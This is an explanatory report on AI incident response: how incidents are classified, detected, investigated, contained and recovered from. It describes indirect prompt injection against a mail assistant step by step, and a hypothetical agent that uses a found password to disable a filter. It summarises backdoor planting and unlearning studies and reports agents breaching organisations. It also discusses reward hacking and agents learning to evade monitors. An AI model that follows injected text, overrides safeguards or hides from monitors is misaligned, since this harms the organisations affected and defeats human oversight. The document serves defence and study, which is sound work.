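Stolen weights are the easiest case to classify, since copying them plainly breaches confidentiality. A rival can also imitate a model by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Raunak and Cihon list distillation under misuse when someone uses it to make an uncensored model. The provider loses something valuable either way, but its server security staff handle theft of the weights, while the people who monitor customer accounts handle distillation.

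The leaked mail also fits existing definitions, but it is difficult to decide who should respond. The deployer knows what was in the mailbox and can disconnect the assistant, but often only the provider can see how the model handled the message or change the product. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response* (2026), an industry framework, has a section on how providers and customers should divide responsibilities. According to ExecutiveGov, participants in NIST's workshop wanted contracts to cover vendors' responsibilities and when vendors must notify customers.

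When a chatbot invents a refund policy, every server and account may be working as intended. Nobody has altered any information, so integrity in the security sense is intact, and owing a customer £200 does not affect national security. If NIST adopts the narrow list of harms, this case falls outside all the US definitions, even though it is probably the most familiar kind of AI failure. The security team still has a small role, because someone may have tampered with the chatbot. McGregor cites Microsoft's chatbot Tay as an example of a security incident. Tay posted racist messages in 2016 after users deliberately taught it to.

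If a criminal uses a model to break into a firm, the firm has an ordinary cybersecurity incident, whether a person or the model wrote the malicious code. To decide whether the model's provider also has an incident, McGregor suggests looking at what the model was supposed to do. If the provider had set the model to refuse such requests and the criminal got around the restriction, the provider has a security incident too. If the criminal runs a freely downloadable model on a private computer, there may be no provider able to respond.

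When an agent exceeds its task, the result can be several kinds of incident at once. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Four AI Agent Incidents Inspire Action Plan to Prepare for Autonomous Attacks* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed in 2026 that prototype agents had breached real organisations during tests. Each breach was a control incident for the laboratory and a break-in for the organisation affected. Minor cases are harder to classify. The Australian assistant that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list crossed an implicit limit, but a security team might reasonably decide that this was not "significant" and leave it to whoever handles complaints.

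An outage harms availability, but "without lawful authority" implies that somebody did something they had no right to do, which does not describe a botched update. If the model helps run a power grid, the outage could count as an AI-induced incident, since Raunak and Cihon list operational failures in critical infrastructure. If a shop's chatbot is down for an afternoon, the outage is an interruption of service. In the first hour nobody may know whether the cause was an attack, so the deployer has to respond before it can classify the outage, treating it as what SP 800-61 calls an adverse event.

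### Should an injected action count as instructed?

A co-founder of the security company Mitiga argues in TechRadar that the definition of a control incident leaves out the people who most need help. A few laboratories train the most capable agents, but tens of thousands of companies use them. The definition doesn't cover a hijacked agent at one of those companies, or the needs of outsiders whom agents harm. The co-founder counts more than 80 cases of unauthorised actions during training or testing, of which the laboratories themselves disclosed about 30 between July and October 2026. About half reached an outside party, and none of the affected organisations listed in the article was training or testing an agent at the time. Mitiga sells security services to such organisations, but the document's stated audience supports the complaint.

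BeyondTrust, a company that sells identity security, raised a practical objection in a sponsored article summarised by Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*. During an incident, responders know which login an agent used, what it had permission to do and what it did, but often not why it acted. Turri (2026) likewise notes in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* that the causes of an AI system's behaviour are hard to work out from what people can observe.

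The argument for the agencies' line is that different causes may need different investigations, as Eurasia Review puts it, even when the results look alike. Suppose an agent sends a confidential file to a stranger. If it was following instructions in a hostile email, responders need to find that email, block it and check who else received it. If it acted without any such instructions, the operator has to examine the task, the permissions and perhaps the model's training. Other agents built on the same model may also be about to do the same thing.

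Counting prompt injections together with agents' own misbehavior would also make it hard to tell how often agents stray on their own. According to Lebanon24, one laboratory reported only six such incidents in 141,006 evaluations, whereas attackers can send prompt injections by the thousand.

The agencies' way of classifying incidents looks right. An injected action is still an AI cybersecurity incident, so a deployer can turn to SP 800-61. But the critics are right that the guide does not yet explain what to do about a hijacked agent. The planned Part A of SP 800-61 might fill that gap. Widening the definition of a control incident would not, because the Key Practices would still be written mainly for laboratories.

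Some cases will have both causes. For example, an attacker might email an agent instructions to forward a contract. A filter blocks the outgoing message, and the agent then finds an administrator's password and uses it to turn the filter off. The attacker never mentioned a password, so using it was arguably not an instructed action. Investigators may argue about that for weeks, but responders must cut off the agent's access the same day.

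## How is an AI incident detected, investigated and contained?

Responders to an AI incident prepare, detect, analyse and contain, just as the hospital with ransomware did. AI mostly changes the evidence they need and what they have to cut off. More than 400 people discussed these changes at NIST's workshop in May 2026, and NIST published the resulting report, IR 8621, on 2 November, according to NIST's announcement, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). Many of the findings concern assumptions that no longer hold, such as that there is one machine to disconnect or that investigators can reproduce what happened. Participants also warned that automated attacks and agents' failures may develop faster than people can react, MeriTalk reports. A company therefore has to make more decisions before an incident.

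### Preparation

A conventional incident response team keeps a list of its computers and software, a contact list, backups and a written plan. For AI, it also needs a list of models, data sources and agents' accounts. The accounts are most often missing from that list.

*Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* (Saul, 2026) draws on the work of the Amazon Web Services (AWS) team that helps customers during security incidents. Saul reports that the customers who respond fastest to incidents involving AI know which accounts their AI systems use, already collect the right records, and have worked out how to contain each system. They don't have more tools or bigger teams. This is one team's experience, without figures, but little of the advice depends on buying anything from AWS.

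An AI system may use service accounts (logins for programs), keys that let one program call another, tokens that let it act for a user, and credentials that agents use to prove their identity to each other. Responders' inventories often omit all of these. If an attacker steals one that isn't listed, the team can't tell what it gives access to, how the system normally uses it or how to revoke it. Saul wants the inventory to record each one's human owner, permissions and usual behaviour, the part of the business that depends on it, and a tested procedure for revoking it. For example, if a payments agent reads invoices with an undocumented key, a responder who revokes that key at the end of the month may also stop the company paying its suppliers.

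The list of models should also show which earlier version could replace each one. The list of data sources should show which AI systems read each source, so the team can trace a poisoned file without asking every department.

While the team looks for the cause of an incident, it also has to decide what to do with the system. Finding the cause can take weeks, according to Brennen's (2026) *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, a presentation of In-Q-Tel's guidance. Before deployment, every AI system should therefore have a short-term containment plan that covers those weeks. A hospital might plan to show its triage model's scores only to senior nurses, or to go back to paper forms.

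The plan has to work for accidents as well as attacks. In 2021, In-Q-Tel analysed 169 publicly reported incidents and found that 95 per cent involved no attacker. Those incidents date from 1988 to 2021, before most companies used language models, and the press is less likely to report a stolen model than a biased one. The exact share is therefore a poor guide to 2026, but a plan that begins with finding an intruder would still fail in many cases.

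Someone must also have the authority to carry out the plan. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) includes a sample chart of duties in which an engineer takes the model offline, the incident commander is accountable for the decision, and lawyers give advice. A company also needs a rule for incidents outside working hours, when lawyers may be unavailable. The coalition recommends quarterly exercises to test such arrangements. In one In-Q-Tel exercise, which involves no attacker, a data scientist discovers bias in a deepfake detector while people are relying on it to judge a video with grave geopolitical consequences.

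### Detection

Conventional security tools collect records from computers, networks and login systems, and raise an alert when activity matches a known attack or is unusually heavy. An agent that exceeds its task may not trigger an alert, because it logs in with its own account, uses tools it has permission to use and works at its normal pace. SC Media's *How to Build an AI Agent Incident Response Program* still advises companies to keep their existing tools and send agents' records to them, because a separate system becomes "a second console nobody watches". This seems right, since a hijacked agent often also leaves traces that conventional tools can detect, such as a login from an unexpected place.

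Some signs of an incident are specific to AI. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests watching for sudden changes in how much text a model processes, which can mean someone is trying to copy or overload the model. A tool call unrelated to the user's request is another sign. A gradual change in a model's answers may come from poisoned data, but it may also mean customers have started asking about something new. Narrow alert rules miss new kinds of failure, and broad ones produce so many false alarms that analysts stop reading the alerts, so companies also need an easy way for users to report odd behaviour.

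The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) explains that many AI incidents first appear to be ordinary cybersecurity incidents, and only later analysis points to the AI. Responders should therefore ask whether an AI system read, wrote or approved each suspicious email or payment.

Participants in NIST's workshop wanted records of activity inside AI systems that conventional tools do not capture, according to ExecutiveGov. There is still little guidance on how to collect these records. A March report based on three workshops and a literature review noted repeated calls for advice on monitoring AI systems after release (NIST, 2026).

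### Reconstructing what happened

In a conventional investigation, analysts copy disks and memory, collect logs and work out which programs ran. But a copy of the server that runs a language model contains the model, not necessarily the email that misled it or the answer it gave. Saul warns that this evidence does not exist unless the company collected it before the incident.

| Record | What it helps investigators establish |
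|---|---|
| The user's request and the standing instructions | What the system was supposed to do |
| Documents and messages the system retrieved | Where a hostile instruction came from, and who else's assistant read it |
| The model's exact output | What the user saw, or what the next program received |
| Tool calls, including refused ones | What the agent did and what it tried to do |
| Model version and settings | Whether an update changed the behaviour |
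| Account, permissions and approvals | On whose authority the agent acted |
| Times and a session number | Which records from different services belong together |

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends most of these records. The October 2026 Key Practices include refused tool calls, which are easy to overlook because they have no effect. An agent that tried four times to open the payroll folder before a permission check stopped it has caused no harm, but investigators would want to know about the attempts.

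The Key Practices also recommend keeping logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, with reliable timestamps, according to National Law Review. They recommend that people verify the key facts and that investigators cross-check the evidence with models from a different family than the one under investigation. The co-founder of Mitiga writes in TechRadar that responders should treat an agent's account of its own actions as a claim to be verified. If an agent reports that it deleted a file, the storage service's log is better evidence of whether it did. A model's explanation of why it did something is also weak evidence, because it can be plausible without being the actual cause.

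Investigators of conventional software often try to reproduce an incident on a test machine. This often fails with AI because outputs vary from run to run, and an AI assistant's answer may depend on something it stored from an earlier conversation. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore tells companies to keep the raw output so that investigators can reconstruct the incident without repeating it.

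Reproducing the incident is still useful for testing an explanation. If investigators suspect a particular email, they can give it to the same version of the model many times, with and without the suspicious paragraph, and compare how often the bad behaviour appears. A few harmless runs do not prove that the email is safe, since an attack that works only some of the time can easily fail three times in a row. Brennen wants organisations to write down their procedure for reproducing and verifying incidents before one happens.

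Analysts can use a language model to search and summarise thousands of conversations, but the logs may contain the hostile instructions that caused the incident, and those instructions may mislead this model too. The coalition warns that attackers can target AI-based forensic tools and suggests running these tools in isolated environments. Isolation limits the damage, but the summary may still be wrong, so a person should read the important records directly.

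Participants in NIST's workshop pointed out that model providers, resellers and cloud companies may control the technical records needed to investigate an incident and the means of repair, and that buying through an intermediary can make access harder. They wanted contracts to include audit rights and commitments to supply evidence. A company that rents its model should ask for these terms before signing, since it will have little bargaining power during an incident.

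### Classifying an attack with MITRE ATLAS

MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of the methods attackers use against AI systems, with case studies. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its widely used catalogue of attacks on ordinary networks. Both divide an attack into tactics, the attacker's aims at each stage (such as gaining initial access), and techniques, the ways of achieving them (such as prompt injection). ATLAS is more useful for following an attack step by step than NIST's catalogue of attacks, which starts from the attacker's ultimate goal.

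Responders who find an email with hidden instructions can record it in ATLAS's terms as indirect prompt injection, which means the instructions came from material the system read rather than from its user. They can then look up what attackers have done after such an injection, and check whether the assistant sent data out, stored the instructions for later or used another tool. The shared name also lets them compare the case with other companies' reports. The Coalition for Secure AI uses ATLAS to plan defences and exercises, and encourages companies to submit cases to ATLAS. NIST lists ATLAS among the sources analysed for a planned standard, ISO/IEC 25870, to decide what every AI incident report should contain.

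ATLAS does not establish whether there was an attacker. In one of the coalition's examples of an agent acting unexpectedly, an assistant closes a curtain when the user says "thanks". That could be a malfunction, or the assistant could have read a calendar invitation with a hidden instruction to wait for that word. Responders have to look at the retrieved documents before they can choose a label, and if they choose too early, they may stop looking for other causes.

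### Keeping evidence without keeping everything

The records that investigators need most are often the most private. Employees ask assistants about illnesses, salaries and disputes with their managers, and the logs may combine those questions with passages from confidential files. Participants in NIST's workshop identified this conflict between investigation and privacy but, as far as MeriTalk reports, did not resolve it. Anyone who steals a full log also gets the company secrets collected in it.

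Deleting records quickly protects privacy but can destroy evidence before anyone knows it is needed. The Mitiga co-founder reports that 72 days passed before Anthropic discovered one of its models had sent a fabricated tip to the police in Philadelphia. A company that deletes prompts after 30 days would already have deleted the prompt. Saul advises keeping records for at least as long as the company usually takes to detect an incident, starting with its most important systems.

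One compromise is to keep the full text for a short time and less revealing records for longer. A log entry might show that at 10:40 an assistant read document 5512 and sent a message to an outside address, without including the text of either. Once an incident begins, the company suspends deletion for the affected conversations only, and allows only the investigators to access them. If an incident is discovered late, only the outline of what happened may remain. That is probably acceptable for a low-risk assistant, but an agent that makes payments needs its records kept longer.

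The coalition recommends setting retention periods when designing the system. National Law Review likewise advises lawyers to reconcile the Key Practices' evidence requirements with privacy duties before an incident. The agencies limit those requirements to what an investigation needs, which helps, but responders rarely know in the first hour what they will need.

### Containment

The usual first step is to disconnect the infected computer from the network. But an AI agent may not be running on the computer where somebody noticed it. The model may run on a provider's servers, the software that directs it in another company's cloud, and its tools in a dozen online services. If the agent holds valid tokens for those services, disconnecting an employee's laptop doesn't cut off its access. The agent may also have passed part of its task to another agent, or scheduled a job to run later. Participants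 in NIST's workshop therefore wanted "authorization-scoped containment", ExecutiveGov reports, in which responders work from the list of what the agent is allowed to do and remove those permissions wherever they apply.

There are four main ways to contain an AI system. The speeds below are rough estimates for a team that has prepared.

| Measure | Speed | Main cost | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
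| Remove tools | Minutes | People do those tasks by hand | The model can still read hostile text and give false answers |
| Revoke credentials | Minutes, or until existing tokens expire | Other programs that share the credentials stop too | Accounts that nobody listed |
| Switch models | Minutes with a tested replacement, days without | Answers change, and connected programs may fail | Hostile text that also works on the replacement |
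| Shut down | Seconds to minutes | The whole service stops, with tasks half finished | Jobs and accounts the agent created elsewhere |

Removing tools is usually the best first step when an assistant follows injected instructions, because it stops the harmful actions and leaves people with a working search tool. Revoking credentials is more urgent when an attacker may have copied them and could use them without the agent. Some services keep accepting a token until it expires, often for about an hour, even after an administrator has disabled the account. Responders need to know which services do this and block the account there separately.

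Switching models is a useful response to a poisoned model or a bad update. It helps much less against prompt injection, because the hostile email is still in the mailbox and the older model may be easier to fool. For simple chatbots, the Coalition for Secure AI lists a similarly limited measure, lowering the "temperature", the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. This makes the model's behavior more consistent, but may not stop it from following the attacker's instruction.

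The coalition's other suggestions depend on how the system works. If an assistant remembers earlier conversations, responders reset its memory. If it searches a document collection, they quarantine the suspicious sources, and if it is an agent, they disable its tools. Resetting the memory can destroy evidence, so the coalition tells responders to copy the memory first. If data is still leaving the company, they can't wait for a complete copy, but they can immediately revoke the system's permission to send data, which leaves the evidence intact, and then copy the memory before clearing it.

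Shutting down an AI system is simple and sometimes necessary, but it can do more damage than the attacker. Saul has seen customers kill an agent and corrupt the data in other systems, or isolate a document store and take down a service that depended on it. An agent stopped halfway through moving 800 customer records may leave some in both places and others in neither. Saul recommends preparing a decision tree for each system that lists the options, the harm each would do to the business and who is authorized to accept that harm. The tree should also include the harm from doing nothing.

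The Key Practices favour stopping quickly. NIST, NSA and CISA want operators to decide in advance how to respond to particular scenarios and to build systems that carry out those responses automatically. According to National Law Review, the agencies recommend automatically shutting down the affected runs, pausing similar agents and revoking any credentials the agent accessed. That last step covers more than the agent's own account, so if the agent opened a file containing an administrator's password, that password has to be changed too.

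This is good advice for a laboratory, which loses time and computing power when it stops a test. Automatic shutdown is harder to justify for an agent that schedules ambulances, because a false alarm could endanger patients. A deployer might automatically block payments above a certain size or messages to unknown recipients, but let a person decide whether to stop the whole service.

Responders to a conventional break-in sometimes watch an intruder before stepping in, to learn what else the intruder controls. Brennen includes the choice between watching and stepping in among nine topics for an AI incident policy. Watching is riskier with an agent that can send hundreds of messages before anyone has read the first, so responders should usually watch only after removing the agent's ability to do harm.

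### What the three response guides add

Nelson and colleagues left most step-by-step advice out of SP 800-61, so responders have to look elsewhere for it. The most practical help is the Coalition for Secure AI's framework, which links the CSF functions to AI tasks, lists the fields a log should contain, and adapts containment to five kinds of system, from a simple chatbot to an agent that searches documents. It includes sample playbooks for prompt injection and poisoned data. But much of it is short checklists that seldom cover what to do when two items conflict, such as when copying evidence would slow the response. It also leaves out the ordinary parts of incident handling, so it is mainly useful to teams that already know them.

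The Japan AI Safety Institute's AI Incident Response System is a conceptual framework, not software, for assessing AI systems before an incident occurs. It rates them on observability (how well the organisation can see what the AI is doing and why) and controllability (how precisely the organisation can limit it). A system with neither is "unmanaged". If a company can see an agent's mistakes but only the vendor can stop it, the company has limited control. If the company can switch the agent off but can't tell which part has failed, it has limited observation and will probably shut down more than it needs to.

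This test is useful to buyers because a product's place on the two scales depends largely on what its vendor allows. The institute gives less help to someone during an incident. It also explores using an AI "incident judge" to infer the cause and limit the effects. That could help when events move too fast for people, but the judge would have to read the same hostile text as the system it judges, and a wrong decision could cause an outage.

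The 2025 playbook from CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative is mainly about cooperation. It contains checklists of the information that AI companies and their customers can voluntarily share about an incident or vulnerability, and explains how CISA handles what it receives. If a company reports a strange email, for example, CISA may already have reports of the same email from twenty others. The playbook adds little on how to investigate or contain an incident within a company.

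A small company could reasonably start with In-Q-Tel's containment plan and the coalition's list of log fields, and use the Japanese scales when it next buys an AI product. Saul similarly suggests starting with one AI system and recording its accounts, its data flows and the ways it can fail.

### An injected message, hour by hour

Suppose the company has extended its mail assistant to the purchasing department and allowed it to send messages once an employee approves them. The reader still has no tools, and the planner still receives only values in a fixed form, such as an email address.

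At 09:10, fourteen employees receive what looks like a supplier's reminder about a contract. The message contains hidden instructions for any model that reads it to give a different address as the supplier's. At 10:15, one employee saves the message in a shared folder. At 10:40, another asks the assistant to send the signed contract to the supplier. The planner makes the right plan, but the reader returns the attacker's address. The approval window accurately displays that address, which differs from the supplier's by one letter, and the employee approves it.

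No alarm goes off, because an authorised account has sent an ordinary message with a person's approval. At 11:30 a third employee, about to send a price list, notices the odd spelling, refuses and calls the helpdesk. The duty responder opens the containment plan and by 11:45 has removed the assistant's permission to send messages or open tickets for all employees. Disconnecting the third employee's laptop would not have protected anyone else. The system checks permissions at every use, so the change takes effect at once. Employees can still use the assistant to search and draft, but they have to send their own mail.

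Around noon the team suspends deletion of the relevant logs and copies the original email, the reader's output, the standing instructions and the record of the model's version. It blocks the attacker's address across the company's mail system. The team leaves the assistant's account working because there is no sign that anyone has stolen its credentials.

By 13:00 the team has found from the logs of retrieved documents that seven employees' assistants have read the message, two of them from the shared folder. It quarantines the emails and the saved copy. If it had searched only the mailboxes, it would have missed the copy, which looked like a trusted company file. In the tool logs, the team finds a second outgoing message, which an employee approved at 11:05 with a delivery schedule attached, bringing the number of documents known to have left the company to two. The team also checks that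 the assistant opened no helpdesk tickets after reading the quarantined message.

At 14:30 an engineer gives the email to the same model in an isolated copy of the system. The first three attempts return the correct address, but the wrong address appears in 6 of 20 runs. With the hidden text removed, it appears in none of another 20. The team records the attack as indirect prompt injection and asks the model's provider whether other customers have reported it.

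At 16:00 the head of purchasing asks for sending to be turned back on before the end of the day. The engineer has tested the only approved replacement model, and the email fooled it in 2 of 20 runs, so the incident commander leaves sending off overnight.

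## How does an organisation recover an AI system after an incident?

Once responders have contained an incident, the organisation has to return the system to a state it can trust. For conventional software, NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), the current revision of SP 800-61, lists the well-established steps: restoring systems from clean backups or rebuilding them, replacing altered files, installing patches, changing passwords and tightening controls. Staff check each backup for signs of compromise before using it, and check the restored system before returning it to service. They bring essential services back in the right order, and declare the recovery over when it meets criteria they set beforehand.

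Recovery is usually a matter of degree. *Guide for Cybersecurity Event Recovery* (Bartock, Cichonski and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a gradient because some parts of a system are always further along than others. That description suits AI well, since an assistant may be fit to search documents days before it is fit to send mail.

### Where the usual routine fails

Conventional recovery relies on staff recognising a clean copy and removing the flaw with a patch, but they may be unable to do either when the damage is in what a model has learned. A backdoored model's file isn't corrupted and need not contain a malicious program, so an ordinary scan finds nothing wrong with it. Older backups may have the same backdoor if the poisoned data arrived months ago. If the model follows instructions in strangers' emails, every earlier version probably does too.

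According to NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile, recovery in the simplest cases means restoring data, updating software or changing credentials. Harder cases require returning to an older version of the system, and the hardest may require retraining the model completely. If earlier models share the flaw, building a model that resists it may also be difficult.

The draft is less convincing on how to check a restored system. It advises organisations to look for leftover poisoning in restored models and training data, but only in the column about AI used for cyber defence. For all other AI systems, the guidance in the same row is that standard practices apply, although a bank's lending model, for example, needs this check as much as a security tool does.

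### Choosing a remedy

The remedy depends on which part of the system is damaged. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends removing poisoned data, rolling a damaged model back to a secure version, and rewriting standing instructions that let an attack through. The table compares the main options for models and their data.

| Remedy | What it removes | Main cost | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
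| Roll back to an earlier model | Whatever the model learned since that version | Later improvements and fixes | Whether the earlier version already had the fault |
| Rebuild the document index | Hostile text that the system looks up | Some documents are unavailable until staff check them | Whether other hostile documents remain |
| Retrain on cleaned data | Behaviour learned from the data taken out | Computing power, time and a full set of new tests | Whether the cleaning missed some poison |
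| Machine unlearning | A particular behaviour or piece of information | Some training, and perhaps some loss of ability | Whether the behaviour or information is really gone |
| Replace the model | Faults peculiar to the old model | New tests, different answers, changes to connected programs | What faults the new model has |

An organisation can roll back a model quickly if it has kept a tested earlier version, but it also needs to restore the data, settings and permissions that match that version. AvePoint's *Can You Back Up an AI Model?* (2026) warns that without them, the restored model may not work properly with the rest of the system. AvePoint has a commercial interest in this subject, but the warning is sound. For example, an older model may misinterpret standing instructions that engineers wrote for the newer one.

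Rebuilding an index is the closest of these remedies to conventional recovery. An assistant that searches by meaning usually relies on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what each passage is about. If someone deletes a hostile file from a shared folder, its embeddings and a copy of its text may remain in the index, so the team has to remove those too. The file has not changed the model, but the coalition points out that users' inputs may later become training data, and wants organisations to track which ones do. Without that record, a team could remove a hostile document from the index and still train the next model on it.

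Retraining from scratch is the most thorough remedy for poisoning, because the new model is never trained on the data that developers removed. It is also usually the most expensive, and it depends on finding the poison. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant a backdoor, so removing 99 per cent of the poisoned documents in a large attack could still leave enough to plant one. If the poison entered during fine-tuning, the developer can repeat only that stage from the clean base model, which costs far less.

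Machine unlearning means training an existing model further so that it loses a behaviour or some information. Unlearned material can sometimes be recovered, so unlearning is a poor remedy for a model that has memorised customers' records. Retraining the model without those records is safer.

### Do backdoors survive?

A developer who knows a backdoor's trigger can fairly easily make the model unlearn the backdoor by training it on many examples in which the trigger appears and the model responds normally. After a real attack, the defender often doesn't know the trigger, so two teams in 2026 tested whether unlearning a known backdoor also removes others.

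In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied six models with 1 billion to 8 billion weights. Most received eight backdoors, each triggered by three unusual words. Depending on the trigger, a model would switch to French or German, write only in capitals or only in lower case, adopt a positive or negative tone, or write a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB". The researchers then removed one backdoor at a time, using 20 training steps (about 84 million tokens of text), and measured the effect on the others.

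In the 8-billion-weight Llama model, unlearning the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, as did unlearning either of the backdoors that changed capitalisation. Unlearning the "Bob" backdoor left the French one almost intact. The fixed sentences were the hardest to suppress this way, and still appeared almost every time after the researchers had unlearned other kinds of backdoor. As a control, the researchers trained the model on clean text alone, which had no effect on the backdoors. This fits the slow weakening that Souly and colleagues saw, and it means that a short round of extra training on clean data is not enough to recover a system.

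Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested something closer to a real recovery. They planted backdoors in agents built on an 8-billion-parameter model, which made the agents delete files, change a password or transfer money. The triggers included a place name, a range of network addresses and a formal style of writing. The researchers then played a defender who knows nothing about the attack, installs a second, known backdoor and then makes the model unlearn it, hoping that this also removes the original.

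Installing the second backdoor erased the original in about 56 per cent of 115 experiments. In the others, the original stayed intact, became weaker, or changed so that the attacker's trigger set off the defender's planted action. Unlearning the second backdoor then removed most of the original backdoors that remained, with the original attack's success rate falling below 5 per cent in 35 of 40 runs. The results were better when the researchers trained the agent to continue with the user's task (21 of 22) than when they trained it to acknowledge the trigger and refuse (14 of 18).

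Models with several backdoors were harder to clean. When a model had two to four, the defender's new backdoor erased only 28 of 78 backdoors. Even when the defender knew one of the original triggers and unlearned it, another backdoor still worked at least 5 per cent of the time in 8 of 60 measurements. Huang and colleagues also found traces of the trigger in the middle layers of a cleaned model, although the model behaved normally. Later training might conceivably reconnect those traces to a harmful action.

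These results are encouraging for a method that needs few resources, but they are hard to use as proof that a particular model has recovered. A defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot test for it, and so cannot tell whether unlearning has worked, as it did in 35 cases, or failed, as it did in 5. All the models were small, and the researchers planted the backdoors themselves. Huang and colleagues cite other work on backdoors designed to survive repeated fine-tuning, which a capable attacker would presumably prefer. Unlearning is therefore a reasonable extra precaution when the owner cannot replace the model, but restoring a version from before the poisoning is better if the owner can identify one.

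### Knowing which copy is clean

To identify a clean version, the organisation needs to know that nobody has altered the stored file and that the model was not already poisoned when it was stored. Digital signatures help detect alterations. The developer signs the model's hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An unsigned hash gives less protection, because an intruder who replaces the model may also be able to replace a hash stored beside it, whereas forging the signature would require the secret key.

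Like a hash, a signature doesn't reveal poisoning that happened during training. To check for that, the organisation needs provenance records showing which data went into each version and when. Suppose a developer learns that someone poisoned a website on 3 March. If the records show that version 4 used only data collected in February, and the signature on version 4 is valid, the developer can return to it with some confidence that it doesn't contain that poison. Without the records, the developer can only guess from the versions' dates.

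A good test of this, from an incident readiness checklist by the security training organisation SANS, is whether a company could prove that nobody had tampered with its files, or could only say that it had found no evidence of tampering. A company can prove this only if it started signing and recording before the incident.

A scenario from the Japan AI Safety Institute shows how missing training logs can block recovery. One company supplies a base model, another fine-tunes it on data that includes some wrong labels, and a third uses the fine-tuned model and gives a business partner incorrect instructions. The supplier says the base model is fine. The company that fine-tuned it has no training logs, so nobody can find the cause, and the customer suspends its use of AI. In the institute's better version, the training history makes it possible to trace the problem to the mislabelled data, and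 the model is returned to a safe state.

The institute also describes a G7 plan for a "software bill of materials" for AI, a machine-readable list of a system's models, datasets and other components, with hashes and signatures to verify them. Such a list would help responders find every product that contains a poisoned dataset, though the institute notes that the list includes no analysis of how a system behaves. The NSA and its international partners also recommended provenance records and digital signatures for AI data in 2025, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats* (2026).

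### Restarting an agent that exceeded its limits

After a control incident, the model may be the one its developer intended to build, with no poisoning to undo. Recovery then depends mostly on the safeguards around the model. National Law Review describes what operators are expected to do at this stage under the October 2026 Key Practices.

Operators rebuild the system from verified baselines, including the model weights, the software that runs the agent, the images its machines start from, and its tool settings. The agent could have changed any of these, and a clean model in an altered environment might still have a hidden way to escape. Operators also patch any vulnerability the agent exploited, or report it if the software belongs to someone else.

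The organisation then tests the safeguards. Monitors, logs, lists of approved network addresses and shutdown mechanisms all have to work before the restart, as The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* also reports. The shutdown test is easy to skip because it interrupts work and everyone expects it to succeed.

The agencies also want evidence that the new controls would have caught the incident, and suggest replaying it. For example, if an agent found a password in a configuration file and used it to reach another company's server, the operator can run the recorded actions against the rebuilt environment. The password should no longer work, the gateway should block the connection, and the monitor should raise an alarm. A replay can expose a fix that doesn't work, but it can't show that the controls would stop the agent if it took another route, so operators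 should also have testers try variations.

Before restarting the system, the operator documents the decision to restart and the remaining risk, and prepares an incident report. A written record makes it harder for a team under pressure to restart simply because nobody objected.

The agencies' most unusual advice is to use "training-safe recovery" after incidents during training. An agent in training receives rewards for completing tasks and becomes more likely to repeat what earned them. It might, for example, get a high score by breaking into the server that holds the answers. If the developer fixes the server but continues training from the latest saved version of the agent, that version may already have learned to break in. It would be safer to return to a version saved before the break-in and discard the reward.

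Penalising the agent whenever a monitor catches it carries a different risk, that the agent may learn to avoid the monitor instead of the behaviour. The developer would then have fewer alarms and a worse problem. Huang and colleagues cite a related 2024 finding by Hubinger and colleagues that training a backdoored model against attacks could teach it to recognise its trigger more precisely without removing the behaviour. The agencies' advice is therefore sensible, but it is more a goal than a procedure, because developers still have to work out which training would remove a problem and which would hide it.

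### When the model belongs to a provider

A company that rents a model cannot retrain it or restore its weights. The Coalition for Secure AI assigns the provider responsibility for the model's robustness and the security of the servers that run it, while the customer is responsible for prompts, filters and detecting incidents in its own product. If the model is poisoned, the provider has to repair it, but the customer has to keep its own work going in the meantime.

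An organisation can recover by switching to a fallback model it has kept ready. If that model comes from a second provider, the organisation needs an account there, standing instructions adapted to the model, and recent results from its own attack tests. It should also find out whether the two services depend on the same underlying model or cloud company, because a shared failure could stop both. Running a freely downloadable model on its own machines avoids this dependence, but the model may be less capable and the organisation has to secure it.

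Providers also withdraw old versions. If a company follows the usual advice to stay on a fixed version and keeps the previous one as its fallback, it may find during an incident that the fallback is no longer available. AvePoint lists withdrawal by a vendor as one of four recovery scenarios to plan for, along with poisoning, attacks such as prompt injection, and gradual changes in a model's performance. The company can ask for a minimum notice period in its contract, and it should test a new fallback before the old one is withdrawn.

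A provider's model can also be unavailable because its safeguards block a request, such as one to examine malicious code. SANS asks security teams what they would do if their model provider refused their files in the middle of an incident, and whether they could switch to computing capacity they already control.

The last fallback is for people to do the work themselves, which is possible only if enough of them still know how and have access to the systems. A purchasing department that has used an assistant for two years may have fewer staff than before, so the plan should list which tasks can wait. Working without the assistant for an occasional afternoon would show whether the plan is realistic.

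### Recovering the mail assistant

The company with the hijacked mail assistant turned off sending on, say, the 20th of the month and left it off overnight. At 09:00 on the 21st, the team searches the document index for the attacker's address and finds it in three more files. Someone saved them in a shared folder at 09:00 on the 9th, 12 days earlier. The team turns off document search and starts checking the logs to see which employees' assistants have read these files.

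The company backs up the index every midnight. Its recovery point objective is 24 hours and its recovery time objective is eight hours. Last night's backup contains the three hostile files, as do the eleven before it. Restoring last night's backup would meet both targets, since it would lose only nine hours of changes and take five hours including testing, but it would also bring back the hostile files. The newest backup without them dates from midnight at the start of the 9th, 297 hours before the discovery. The company keeps 14 nightly backups, so it would have deleted this one two days after the discovery.

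The index gains about 400 documents a day, or roughly 5,000 since the clean backup. The originals are still in their folders, but the assistant cannot find them until someone puts them back into the index. Provenance records show that employees wrote 4,400 of them and 600 came from outside. The team estimates two hours to restore the old index, one hour to add the employees' documents and three hours for tests.

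| Option | Time until search returns | Documents missing at that point | Main remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
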